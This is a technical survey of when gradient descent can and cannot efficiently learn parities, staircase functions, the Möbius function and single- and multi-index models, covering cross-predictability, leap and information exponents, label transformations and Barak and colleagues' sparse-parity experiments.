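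They proved that noisy gradient descent on a network of polynomial size cannot learn in polynomially many steps if the cross-predictability shrinks faster than every inverse power of n. For parities this happens whenever k grows with n, however slowly. When k is fixed, the cross-predictability shrinks only as a power of n, and the theorem doesn't apply. The required noise is exponentially small. Gaussian elimination would still work with label noise of that size, so the failure comes from the way gradient descent uses the data. Abbe and Sandon proved a similar result for methods that use only a little of the information in each example, such as those that update a few weights at a time.

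They doubt that ordinary image and sound tasks have such low cross-predictability. The objects in a photograph correlate with whether it was taken outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A network with random weights is likely to compute something that correlates slightly with the colour of that pixel, and training can build on that correlation.

### Small batches and fine arithmetic

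A batch gradient averages over a few specific examples, and with precise enough arithmetic it can reveal those examples. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, used this to show that stochastic gradient descent, which trains on random batches, can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination, if each batch has one example and the designer can choose the network and its starting weights.

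Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) extended the result to larger batches in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*. Let b be the batch size, and let ρ′ be the precision to which the computer rounds each gradient entry, where entries lie between −1 and 1.

- If bρ′ is below ⅛, gradient descent on a suitable network can imitate any learner that uses individual examples.
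- If b(ρ′)² exceeds a logarithmic factor, gradient descent on any network is no more powerful than statistical queries.

At a precision of 1/256, a batch of 31 examples satisfies the first rule, while the second rule requires a batch larger than 65,536 times the logarithmic factor. What is possible with batch sizes between these limits is unknown. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds numbers near 1 to about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so batches of up to about two million examples satisfy the first rule. Rounding alone therefore doesn't turn normal training into a statistical-query learner.

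The imitation extracts single examples from averages. In a batch of 32, the share of examples with a given property is always a multiple of 1/32, so an answer with an error below 1/64 gives the exact count. The learner counts how many examples in the batch start with 0 and how many with 1, then picks 0 or 1 at random in proportion to the counts. It extends this prefix bit by bit, using a new batch each time. Once exactly one example in a batch matches the prefix, the other answers from that batch give the rest of the example. With a batch of 32, a prefix of five or six bits is usually enough. The learner repeats this to collect as many complete examples as it needs, and can then run any algorithm on them.

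The networks in these proofs are built to run an algorithm, and nobody trains networks this way in practice. Some weights store the extracted examples, other parts carry out the algorithm, and the starting weights contain the program. Abbe and colleagues use a special activation function with five straight pieces, one of them flat in the middle so that stored weights don't drift. With ReLU neurons, their construction would need some of the weights to stay frozen during training. The construction is also slow. Their formula allows about 312,000 batches, more than the number of candidate sets of four bits, to extract the 60 examples that elimination needs for 51 bits with a 10 percent chance of failure.

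*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* acknowledges that there may be no practical reason to train like this, but concludes that every negative result about deep learning needs additional constraints. A theorem that training is slow must assume something about the network, its starting weights or the errors in its gradients. An ordinary network with random starting weights has no obvious way to isolate single examples, but that doesn't prove it can't.

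### From a class of parities to one

The bounds so far concern a random or worst-case member of a class, while a real network trains on a single function. In *On the non-universality of deep learning*, Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022) use a symmetry argument to obtain bounds for a single function. If the first layer connects every input to every neuron, and its starting weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, then shuffling the input positions in the same way in every example does not change the chance of success. A network that learns x₁x₂x₃x₄ must therefore learn every other parity of four bits just as well.

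They measure the size of the resulting class by its alignment, C. This is the largest average squared correlation that any one function can have with all the shuffled versions of the target. For a parity of degree k it is 1/N. Their theorem covers gradient descent with learning rate η, in which the length of the network's gradient is capped at R and random noise with standard deviation τ is added to every parameter at each step. The probability of beating a trivial prediction by more than ε in squared error after T steps is at most

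(ηR / 2τ) × √(TC) + C/ε

Suppose ηR is 100 times τ. The first term then reaches ½ after 25 steps for 4 bits out of 51, and after about 25 billion steps for 25 bits out of 51. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, although a larger network usually needs a larger R.

The same argument shows which functions a fully connected network can begin to learn. If the starting weights are independent and symmetric around zero, polynomial-time noisy gradient descent can do noticeably better than always predicting 0 only when the target has a noticeable Fourier coefficient of very low or very high degree, where "very high" means that the parity leaves out at most a fixed number of bits. Whenever this condition holds, a suitable two-layer network is enough, so extra depth doesn't enlarge the set of functions that networks can begin to learn.

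Abbe and Boix-Adserà list two main limitations. The theorem requires noise in the gradient, and the input distribution must stay the same when the positions are shuffled. Uniform bits meet the second requirement, but photographs do not, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other.

A separate result covers stochastic gradient descent with one new example per step and does not assume noise in the gradient. The target is the sum of all the ±1 inputs modulo 8, and the labels contain random noise. If the distribution of starting weights is symmetric around zero, flipping the signs of some inputs makes no difference to training, so a network that learns this sum must also learn every version of it with an unknown pattern of flipped signs. That problem is at least as hard as noisy parity, so fully connected networks cannot learn the function in polynomial time if noisy parity is hard.

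### The parity of all the bits

Symmetry arguments don't show that the parity of all 51 bits is hard to learn, because there is only one such function and reordering the bits leaves it unchanged. Yet networks with the usual starting weights fail to learn it. Abbe and Sandon tested a similar task using pictures of a 13-by-13 grid in which each square was black with probability ½, and the label was the parity of the number of black squares. A network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons fitted its 1,000 training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. But with so few pictures, the network could memorize the labels, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a weak gradient.

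Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that a single fixed parity, including the parity of all the bits, is hard to learn for a standard network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and random Gaussian initial weights. Training uses the exact gradient plus Gaussian noise. The loss is minus the correlation between the network's output and the label, which keeps only the part of the gradient that depends on the target. For a parity of |S| bits, the correlation after T steps is still at most exp(−|S|/18) with high probability.

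The proof uses the fact that the derivative of the output with respect to a ReLU neuron's offset depends on whether w·x + b is positive, so the gradient contains the Fourier coefficient of that yes-or-no function on S. When all the weights w are equal and b is 0, the function is a majority vote, whose coefficients can be fairly large. For 51 bits, the coefficient on the full set is about 0.056. When the weights are Gaussian, Shoshani and Shamir show that the average square of the coefficient is below 6 exp(−|S|/4), so its typical size is at most about 0.004 for 51 bits and falls exponentially as bits are added. With gradients this small, the noise dominates and the weights move randomly.

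The theorem requires |S| to be at least 72 times the logarithm of a quantity that grows with the width, the input length and the number of steps. For a network of width 100, with starting weights and noise of standard deviation 1, it covers the parity of 1,000 bits for one step and the parity of 2,000 bits for about a million steps. It therefore doesn't apply to 51-bit inputs or to a parity of four bits. The proof also needs the distribution of the weights to remain the same in every direction, so it uses Gaussian noise and the correlation loss. Shoshani and Shamir have a similar result for the squared loss, but only for a network with a single neuron.

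Whether gradient descent can learn a fixed function can depend on the starting weights. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) shows this for parities that include all but a fixed number of the bits. Stochastic gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network learns them with perfect accuracy if the starting weights are random values of +1 and −1. The same kind of network cannot learn them with Gaussian starting weights, the correlation loss and gradients of limited precision.

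### The Möbius function

The symmetry argument also works for fixed functions that are not parities, such as the Möbius function μ. For a positive whole number n, μ(n) is 0 if n is divisible by a square larger than 1. Otherwise n is a product of different primes, and μ(n) is +1 if the number of primes is even and −1 if it is odd. For example, μ(6) = 1, μ(30) = −1 and μ(12) = 0. Mathematicians have long believed that the signs of μ behave like random coin tosses.

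Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (Not) Learning the Möbius Function*, proved that fully connected networks with Gaussian starting weights cannot efficiently learn the Möbius function by noisy gradient descent. The network receives a number either as its digits in a prime base or as its remainders after division by many primes, with each digit or remainder encoded as a point on a circle. If the number of steps and the precision of the gradient grow only polynomially with the number of digits d, the chance of doing noticeably better than always predicting 0 shrinks faster than any inverse power of d.

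Gaussian starting weights have no preferred direction, so rotating the circles doesn't affect training. The alignment then equals the largest squared correlation between the Möbius function μ and a family of simple functions of the digits, which in base 2 are the parities. Unlike a parity, which has all its weight on one term, μ spreads its weight so thinly that no single term correlates noticeably with it. Number theorists had already proved this for binary digits and for remainders, and Pozdnyakov extended it to digits in any prime base.

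The proven upper bound on the correlation is small only for very long numbers. For numbers with d binary digits, it is 2^(−d^(1/10)), which is about ¼ at 1,000 digits and drops below 0.01 only at about 170 million. The true correlations may be far smaller, because Pozdnyakov did not try to find the best exponent.

The theorem also does not cover other encodings and training methods, such as a transformer that learns its own encoding of the digits and trains by ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Pozdnyakov expects such a transformer to fail to learn μ too, but has no proof. He cites experiments by David Lowry-Duda in which transformers trained on remainders learned to predict better than chance whether a number has a square factor, but struggled to predict μ itself any better than guessing.

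## Which functions are slow to learn: degree, leap and information exponent

For parities, the number of steps that gradient descent needs grows as a power of n, and the exponent rises with the degree k. One might expect the degree to set the exponent for every function. Two functions of n uniform bits show that it doesn't:

- x₁x₂x₃x₄
- x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

The parity and the staircase both have degree 4 and depend on the same four bits. Theorists call the second function a staircase because each term adds just one new bit. Its labels are whole numbers between −4 and 4 instead of ±1. Gradient descent learns the staircase far faster than the parity.

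### One bit at a time

Take a single neuron aσ(w·x) in a network whose output is still close to 0. Under the squared loss, each step changes the weight w_j in proportion to the average of

y × σ′(w·x) × x_j

where σ′ is the derivative of σ. Suppose the label is the staircase. Its term x₁ contributes the average of σ′(w·x) to the change in w₁, because x₁² = 1. That average is not small, so w₁ grows immediately. The term x₁x₂ contributes the average of σ′(w·x)x₁ to the change in w₂. This is close to 0 while w₁ is small, but once w₁ has grown, σ′(w·x) depends noticeably on x₁, and w₂ starts to grow too. The third and fourth bits follow in the same way.

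If the label is x₁x₂x₃x₄ alone, the change in w₁ is proportional to the average of σ′(w·x)x₂x₃x₄, which for small weights is roughly proportional to w₂w₃w₄. Starting weights are typically about 1/√n in size, so this product is about n^(−3/2), or 0.003 for n = 51 bits. The label has no easier term to learn first, so all four weights have to grow together from this weak signal.

Degree does determine how many examples linear methods need. These methods, which include kernel methods, fix their features in advance and train only the weights on them. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) proved that any such method needs at least about n⁴ examples to learn a function of degree 4, whether it is the staircase or the parity. A network can do better on the staircase because training changes its features.

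### Leap

*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, identified which functions a network can learn in this stepwise way. A function has the merged-staircase property if its nonzero terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. The sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has the property, and so does the majority of three bits. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ lacks it because x₃x₄ adds two new bits.

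A two-layer network can learn a function of a fixed number of bits from a number of examples proportional to n only if the function has this property. This has been proved for very wide networks in which each neuron contributes only a small share of the output. The property is also sufficient, except for functions whose coefficients take special values, which can make the training dynamics symmetric and leave the network stuck.

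The leap extends this idea to functions that need larger jumps. To compute it, put the nonzero terms in some order, count the new bits that each term adds, and note the largest count. The leap is the smallest value that this largest count can take over all possible orders. The functions in this table all have degree 4:

| Function | Leap | Predicted steps | Predicted total time |
|---|---|---|---|
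| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1 | n | n² |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 | n | n² |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 3 | n² | n³ |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | n³ | n⁴ |

The predictions come from a conjecture in the 2023 paper and leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The conjecture covers online training with the squared loss and one new example per step. Under this conjecture, a fully connected network whose starting weights favour no direction learns a function of leap L in about n^(L−1) steps, or about n steps when L is 1. Each step computes about n derivatives per neuron, so the exponent for total time is one higher. If the input doubles in length, the staircase should take about twice as many steps and the parity about eight times as many.

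### How much of the leap conjecture is proved

For uniform bits, the case L = 1 largely follows from the 2022 theorem. For larger leaps, Abbe and colleagues proved an upper bound only for independent standard normal inputs. Their proof covers two-layer networks with a smooth activation learning sums of nested products, such as x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄. It also modifies training so that the first layer trains before the second and a projection keeps the first-layer weights from growing too large. Learning a single product of D inputs then takes about n^(D−1) steps. If first-layer training stops earlier by more than a certain logarithmic factor, a narrow enough network cannot fit the product at all, whatever its second-layer weights. Progress therefore does not appear in the error until shortly before the end.

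The paper also proves a lower bound. Learners restricted to correlational queries need on the order of n^L queries for uniform bits, which matches the predicted total time. For Gaussian inputs, the proven bound is only n^(L/2). Neither bound strictly applies to online training, which uses single examples rather than averages with a fixed tolerance. The paper's figure of n³ steps for a parity of four bits is therefore a conjecture, supported by a matching query bound and by experiments.

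In one experiment, a network with 300 neurons learned a function of 100 bits that was the sum of x₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits. The terms add 1, 4, 4 and 5 new bits, so the leap is 5. The error stayed flat for long stretches and fell sharply each time the network learned the next group of bits. The stretches lasted roughly n, n³, n³ and n⁴ steps. A parity of 14 bits without the shorter terms would have leap 14, so the predicted time is n¹³ steps.

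The leap measures how long it takes to find the relevant bits. Combining them can also be slow. In another experiment by Abbe and colleagues, with 50 Gaussian inputs, a two-layer network of width 1,000 quickly picked out the three relevant inputs of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ but was slow to fit the three terms. A five-layer network fitted them sooner. With a fixed number of relevant bits, this extra time does not grow with n, but it could exceed the time spent finding the bits if there are many of them.

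A learner can also need fewer queries if it chooses each one based on earlier answers. Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, compared these adaptive learners with non-adaptive learners, which must fix all their queries in advance. With correlational queries, an adaptive learner needs about n queries to learn the staircase, while a non-adaptive learner needs about n⁴. The only term that contains x₄ has four bits, and the non-adaptive learner must search for all four together because it cannot use what it has found about the first three. They liken the non-adaptive case to learning from a single gradient step.

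### Gaussian inputs and the information exponent

Much of the theory uses Gaussian inputs because they have no preferred direction. The learner then has to find a hidden direction instead of a hidden set of positions. In a single-index model, the label is y = f(v·x), where v is an unknown vector of length 1 and f is a fixed function of one variable. The projection z = v·x is a standard normal variable.

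The Hermite polynomials play the part that parities play for bits. The first four are

- He₁(z) = z
- He₂(z) = z² − 1
- He₃(z) = z³ − 3z
- He₄(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3

Any two different Hermite polynomials have correlation 0 when z is Gaussian. The information exponent of f is the smallest p ≥ 1 for which f(z) has a nonzero correlation with the Hermite polynomial He_p(z). The functions z³ and z³ − 3z both have degree 3, but z³ has information exponent 1, because the average of z³ × z is 3, while z³ − 3z has information exponent 3. The leap of a single-index function also equals p, because for Gaussian inputs the leap counts each new variable by the degree of its Hermite polynomial.

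*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) introduced the exponent through the shape of the loss. Let w be the learner's current guess at v, also of length 1, and let α = w·v be their overlap. In the paper's setting, the average loss depends only on α, and p is the lowest power of α in its expansion around α = 0. A random guess has an overlap of about 1/√n, so training starts very close to α = 0, where a large p makes the loss almost flat.

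They proved that online training needs about n examples when p = 1, about n log n when p = 2 and about n^(p−1) when p is 3 or more. The lower and upper limits differ only by logarithmic factors. Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, give a short calculation that explains these powers. The average gradient has a component of about α^(p−1) towards v, while the gradient from one example has a squared length of about n, nearly all of it noise. With the best learning rate, one step then increases α by about

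α^(2p−3) / n

on average. Starting from α = 1/√n with p = 3, the first increases are about n^(−5/2), and α needs about n² steps to reach a fixed size. When p = 2 the increase is proportional to α, so α grows exponentially and takes about n log n steps.

Once the overlap is clearly above zero, the remaining training takes only about n steps. Ben Arous and colleagues found that when p is 2 or more, the share of examples used after the initial search shrinks to zero as n grows.

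### Closing a gap with smoothing

A learner that uses correlations can do better than plain online training. Damian, Nichani and colleagues restate a lower bound for this problem, which says that a learner needs a tolerance of at most about n^(−p/4) unless it makes exponentially many correlational queries. Setting the tolerance to the typical sampling error, 1/√(number of examples), gives a requirement of about n^(p/2) examples. This conversion is a rule of thumb, because sampling errors are not worst-case errors. Ignoring constants, for p = 3 and n = 1,000 the bound is about 32,000 examples, while online training needs about a million.

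They closed this gap by changing the loss. Instead of evaluating it at w, they averaged it over points w + λu, rescaled to length 1, where u is a random direction perpendicular to w. Averaging shrinks the noise in the gradient more than the signal, so the search is faster. The number of examples for the search falls to about

n^(p−1) / λ^(2p−4)

The largest λ that the theorem allows is n^(1/4), which gives n^(p/2) and matches the bound. At n = 10,000, this λ is 10, so the loss is averaged over points far from w. The algorithm turns the smoothing off once the overlap is large. The proof assumes that the learner knows f and only has to find v.

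### Transforming the label

A correlational query contains the label only as a factor y. If the label takes more than two values, a general query can use y² or y³ instead, and this can reveal much more. Joshi and colleagues give an example with four relevant bits:

y = x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₄ + x₁x₃x₄ + x₂x₃x₄

No single bit and no pair of bits correlates with y, so the leap is 3. But cubing the label gives

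y³ = 10y + 6(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)

For instance, if all four bits are +1, y is 4 and both sides equal 64. If one bit is −1, y is −2 and both sides equal −8. The average of y³x_j is therefore 6 for each of the four relevant bits and 0 for every other bit. A learner that can query this average finds all four relevant bits with n queries, whereas it would need about n³ correlational queries.

The same trick works for Gaussian inputs. For y = z³ − 3z, the average of yz is 0, but the average of y³z is 324, so cubing the label lowers the information exponent from 3 to 1. For y = z⁴ − 6z² + 3, squaring the label lowers the exponent from 4 to 2. No transformation of the label can lower it to 1, because y takes the same value at z and −z, so any function of y has zero correlation with z.

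The generative exponent, p*, is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the label can achieve. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) introduced it and proved that, under the same rule of thumb for tolerance, efficient statistical-query learners need about n^(p*/2) examples, or n if that is larger. The paper also gave an efficient algorithm that uses about that many.

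| f(z) | p | Plain online training | Bound for correlational queries | p* | Bound for general queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z³ | 1 | n | n | 1 | n |
| z² − 1 | 2 | n log n | n | 2 | n |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | n² | n^1.5 | 1 | n |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | n³ | n² | 2 | n |

The gap between the two exponents can be infinite. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues consider y = zξ, where ξ is independent Gaussian noise. Given z, the label averages to 0, so correlational queries provide no information about v. The square of the label averages to z², so the generative exponent is 2.

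Every polynomial f has a generative exponent of at most 2, but other functions can be harder. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues constructed smooth functions with any chosen generative exponent. For the harder ones, even general queries need many more examples than would be enough to determine v.

### How gradient descent can transform a label

With the squared loss and a new batch at every step, the gradient uses the label only through correlations. Using the same batch twice changes this. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, illustrate the effect with one neuron σ(w·x) that starts at w = 0 and takes two steps on a single example. Keeping only the part of the gradient that involves the label, the first step sets w to ησ′(0)yx, where η is the learning rate. When the same example comes back,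 the input to the neuron is

w·x = ησ′(0)|x|²y

which is a constant c times the label. The second step therefore adds a multiple of

yσ′(cy)x = (σ′(0)y + σ″(0)cy² + ½σ‴(0)c²y³ + …) x

and this contains the square and the cube of the label. With a new example instead, w·x would be much smaller and would not depend on the new label. The effect needs a fairly large learning rate, because |x|² is about n and c has to stay at a fixed size as n grows.

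Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, proved that two gradient steps on the same batch, with a number of examples proportional to n, are enough to learn any hidden direction that correlates with some polynomial of the label. In simulations with 5,000 inputs and 15,000 examples, when f was z³ − 3z, a single ReLU neuron gained a clear overlap with v after two steps on the same batch, but none when trained on new batches. When f was z⁴ − 6z² + 3, neither method made progress in a fixed number of steps, because f(z) = f(−z).

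Abbe and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that reusing examples could reduce the number needed to about n^(L/2) at best. Dandi and colleagues disproved this by showing that many functions of large leap can be learned from a number of examples proportional to n.

Lee and colleagues extended the analysis from a first overlap to an accurate prediction. They proved that about n examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for every polynomial f, including the symmetric ones. For functions with p* above 2, their theorem uses n^(p*−1) examples, more than the bound for general queries. The proof trains one layer at a time and gives the neurons specially designed activation functions. In their experiment, an ordinary ReLU network with 1,024 neurons learned z³ − 3z from roughly n reused examples, while online training achieved no useful overlap even with a number of examples on the order of n².

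The loss function can have the same effect without any reuse. The slope of the absolute loss |y − ŷ| depends only on whether the label is above or below the prediction, so it is a nonlinear function of the label. Joshi and colleagues proved that gradients of this loss are as powerful as general statistical queries for finding the relevant inputs of any function of a few variables. For the sum of four triples above, using this loss reduces the number of queries from about n³ to about n.

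### Several hidden directions

Since 2024, researchers have extended these results to multi-index models, in which the label depends on several hidden directions. *The Generative Leap* (2025) combines the leap with label transformations. At each stage, the learner knows some of the directions and may use both the label and the input's components along them. The generative leap, k*, is the largest exponent over all the stages, and it never exceeds the leap for correlational queries. Efficient learning takes about n^(k*/2) examples. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) notes that k* is at most 2 for almost all common models, and proves that a two-layer network can learn such models from about n examples in about n² time. The proof assumes that a single transformation of the label reveals all the directions at second order.

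Two other papers show limits to these positive results. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) considers models in which the number of hidden directions grows as a power of n. The exponent in the number of examples can then be arbitrarily large, even with general queries. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that with heavy label noise, efficient learning can require many more examples than the information-theoretic minimum, even for functions that otherwise seem favourable. The same noise effect appears when the label is a sum of several similar neurons and the learner has to tell them apart. Dandi and colleagues had already seen a similar difficulty without noise, when their network found the sum of two hidden directions but could not separate them in a fixed number of steps.

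### Why parities stay hard

None of these workarounds helps with a parity of uniform bits, because any function of a ±1 label is a constant plus a multiple of the label. For example, squaring the label gives 1 and cubing it returns the label. The expression yσ′(cy) from a reused example also reduces to this form. Joshi and colleagues prove that general and correlational queries therefore have the same leap whenever labels are ±1. With uniform bits, a parity of k bits has leap k for both, although reusing data can still reduce the number of distinct examples.

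A product of Gaussian inputs looks like a parity but is easier to learn. Let y = z₁z₂z₃, where the factors are three hidden Gaussian inputs. Changing the signs of z₁ and z₂ together leaves y the same, so no transformation of y correlates with z₁. But y² tends to be large when z₁² is large. The average of y²(z₁² − 1) is 2, compared with 0 for an irrelevant input, so a learner can detect the relevant inputs from their size. A ±1 bit always has size 1, so this method fails for parities of bits. We can therefore infer little about parities from the fast learning results for Gaussian polynomials.

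### Skewed bits

Changing the inputs is more effective than changing the label, as the earlier example of bits with mean ½ showed. Suppose, more generally, that each bit is independent and has mean m. Writing each bit as m + (x_j − m) and multiplying out the parity of k bits produces terms of every size, including single bits. The average of y(x_j − m) is then

m^(k−1) × (1 − m²)

for a relevant bit and 0 for an irrelevant one. Every relevant bit now shows up by itself, so in the framework of Joshi and colleagues, which allows any distribution with independent inputs, the leap drops from k to 1.

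The exponent alone exaggerates the benefit when the skew is slight. If each bit equals +1 in 55 percent of examples, m is 0.1, and for a parity of four bits the average is about 0.001. Detecting it takes about a million examples, which is about four times the number of four-bit sets that can be chosen from 51 bits. For any fixed skew, searching through single bits eventually becomes faster than searching through sets of four as n grows, because the average doesn't depend on n.

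In 2020, Amit Daniely and Eran Malach showed that gradient descent on a neural network can learn parities when the input distribution is modified. According to Abbe and colleagues, the modified distribution makes the relevant inputs correlate with the label, and the analysis uses exact gradients, as if the data were unlimited.

The datasets with an easy cue also have non-uniform inputs, but their skew gives no such help, because the label still correlates only with the cue and the full hidden parity. The leap theorems don't strictly apply because these inputs are not independent, but counting the new bits at each step is still informative. In the running example, the cue adds two bits, and the hidden set, which shares none of them, still adds four. If the cue were x₁x₂ and the hard feature x₁x₂x₃x₄, learning the cue would reveal two of the hidden bits and leave two to find.

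## How gradient descent finds a sparse parity, and how near it comes to the bound

A lower bound predicts a delay only if training comes close to it. Training comes fairly close for small sparse parities, and Barak and colleagues explained how. No single bit correlates with the label, but a neuron's gradient multiplies the label by a nonlinear function of all the bits, and that function contains parities of many sizes. The first gradient therefore already contains a weak signal about which bits are in the hidden set.

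### The majority vote in a neuron's gradient

Suppose a single ReLU neuron starts with all n weights equal to 1 and an offset of 0, and n is odd. Its derivative with respect to the weight w_i is x_i if the bits add up to more than zero, and 0 if they don't. A majority vote of the bits thus switches the neuron on or off, and the derivative equals

½x_i + ½x_i Maj(x)

where Maj is the majority function.

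Under the correlation loss, −yŷ, each entry of the gradient is minus the average of the label times this derivative. If bit i belongs to the hidden set, multiplying the label by x_i cancels that bit and leaves the parity of the other k − 1. If bit i is irrelevant, the multiplication adds it and gives a parity of k + 1 bits. Apart from its sign, each entry is therefore half the Fourier coefficient of the majority function on those k − 1 or k + 1 bits. Random starting weights of +1 and −1 change only the signs of the entries.

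Majority treats all bits alike, so its coefficient on a set depends only on the number of bits in the set, the order m. Coefficients of even order are zero. For odd m, with h = (n − 1)/2, the size is

[(h choose (m − 1)/2) / (2h choose m − 1)] × (2h choose h) / 2^(2h)

For n = 51, this gives:

| Order m | Number of sets | Size of each coefficient | Share of the total squared weight |
|---|---|---|---|
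| 1 | 51 | 0.112 | 64% |
| 3 | 20,825 | 0.0023 | 11% |
| 5 | 2,349,060 | 0.00015 | 5% |

As n grows, the shares in the last column hardly change, but the number of sets grows as nᵐ. Each squared coefficient therefore shrinks as n^(−m), and each coefficient as n^(−m/2). For a relevant bit, m = k − 1, so its gradient entry is about n^(−(k−1)/2) in size.

In the running example, with k = 4, the entry is about 0.00115 for each relevant bit and 0.00007 for each irrelevant one. Their ratio is exactly (n − k)/(k − 1), which is about 16 here. Barak and colleagues call the difference between the two coefficients the Fourier gap. If every entry of the estimated gradient has an error below half the gap between the exact entries, the k largest entries in absolute value are those of the relevant bits.

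### How many examples make the gap visible

By the 1/g² rule, an entry of 0.00115 stands out from the noise after about 760,000 examples. Ranking all four relevant bits above the other 47 with more than 90 percent reliability takes about ten million examples. Going from 51 bits to 101 multiplies the 760,000 by about eight. This is the increase expected if the number of examples grows as n^(k−1), which is n³ here. The leap conjecture gives the same exponent for online training.

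The constant factors are large, though, so at this size brute force takes less computation than finding the hidden set from one neuron's gradient. Testing all 249,900 candidate sets against 28 examples takes about seven million evaluations, while computing 51 gradient entries for each of ten million examples takes about 500 million.

The calculation also fails for odd k, because k − 1 and k + 1 are then even and the majority function has no even-order coefficients. A nonzero offset fixes this by making the vote lopsided. Barak and colleagues found that some of their networks needed such offsets to learn odd-degree parities.

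Barak and colleagues also proved that a whole network can learn to compute the parity, beyond finding the relevant bits. Their proof covers even k, the hinge loss max(0, 1 − yŷ), and starting weights of ±1. Weight decay shrinks the weights at each step, and the first step uses enough of it to erase the starting weights, leaving only the gradient, which is large on the relevant bits. All later steps train only the second layer, which is an easy convex problem. The network's width depends only on k and grows roughly as 2ᵏ, because the proof needs a few neurons whose starting signs on the relevant bits happen to agree.

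This proof requires a batch of about nᵏ examples, n times as many as it takes to detect the gap. The irrelevant weights are individually small, but there are almost n of them, and their errors add up to about √n times the error in one. Keeping the total error small requires gradients that are √n times more precise, which takes n times as many examples.

### What happened in training

The experiments covered much more than the theorem. Barak and colleagues trained 15 main types of network, including ReLU networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 neurons, networks with polynomial activations, and single neurons with a zigzag or sinusoidal activation. They combined these with three loss functions, three kinds of random starting weights and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. For every combination, and every pairing of n = 10, 20 or 30 with k = 2, 3 or 4, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within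 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs.

Small transformers and ReLU networks with only k neurons were less reliable. Both needed batches of at least 16, and the transformers also needed Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each parameter.

For small n, the number of steps grew as n^(αk), where the constant α depended on the type of network, so the exponent wasn't exactly k − 1.

With a batch size of 1, the step limit allowed only 100,000 examples, but some runs learned a parity of 4 bits out of 30. By the calculation above, a single fixed neuron with 31 inputs would need about two million examples to rank the bits reliably. Training therefore needs fewer examples than the initial gradient alone would. This may be partly because the gap grows as the weights move. Barak and colleagues computed this gap exactly for a small sinusoidal neuron and found that it increased during training.

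A ReLU network of width 100 also learned a parity of 3 bits out of 50 when 49 percent of the labels were wrong. This much label noise multiplies the gap by 0.02, so the network needs about 2,500 times as many examples as with clean labels. Gaussian elimination would fail at that noise level, so the network can't have been using a hidden version of that algorithm.

### Evidence against random search

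The error stays at chance for most of a run and then falls suddenly. Several observations by Barak and colleagues rule out the weights wandering at random until they hit the answer, although that would also fit this pattern.

Barak and colleagues recorded convergence times over a million runs. A random search that tests one candidate per step is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, so about 6,900 in a million of its runs (0.7 percent) would finish in less than a hundredth of the median time. They saw no successes near the start, although some runs took much longer than usual.

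Runs from the same starting weights took similar times even with different random examples, so the starting weights account for most of the variation in how long runs take.

Extra width also helped less than it would in a random search. If each neuron searched independently, a network with ten times as many neurons would finish in about a tenth of the time. Barak and colleagues varied the width from 1 to 3 million for parities of 3 bits out of 30, 40 and 50, with 1,000 runs at each setting. Beyond a certain width, the typical time stopped improving, and wide networks mainly had fewer very slow runs.

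The network makes steady progress even while its error stays on a plateau. Each weight moves like a random walk with a slight drift. After t steps, drift has moved each relevant weight a distance proportional to t, while noise has moved every weight a distance proportional to √t, so the drift eventually exceeds the noise. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It grew throughout the plateau, at a different rate than in training on noise. The error fell only once the relevant weights had grown larger than all the others.

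### Why the error falls so late

A simpler model allows an exact calculation of the plateau. Barak and colleagues split the input into k blocks, each with one relevant bit, and let the network multiply together k weighted sums, one for each block. Under the correlation loss, the average gradient changes only the k relevant weights. If these all start at 1, they share a common value v that grows according to

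dv/dt = v^(k−1)

For k = 4, the solution is v = 1/√(1 − 2t), which becomes infinite at t = ½. Each weight's gradient is the product of the other three, so the weights grow slowly at first and then very rapidly.

The irrelevant weights keep their starting values and act as noise, so the error stays near 50 percent until v is large enough relative to them. With four blocks of 100 bits, the error falls below 49 percent when v reaches 5, after 96 percent of the training time has passed. For k of 3 or more, this share approaches 100 percent as the blocks get longer.

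Barak and colleagues also proved that stochastic gradient descent can train this network at any batch size, but their upper bound on the number of steps is about (n/k)^(2k−1). For k = 4 that grows as n⁷, well above the n³ suggested by the size of the gap. The theorem is therefore much less useful for predicting how long training takes than the exact calculation is for explaining the shape of the learning curve.

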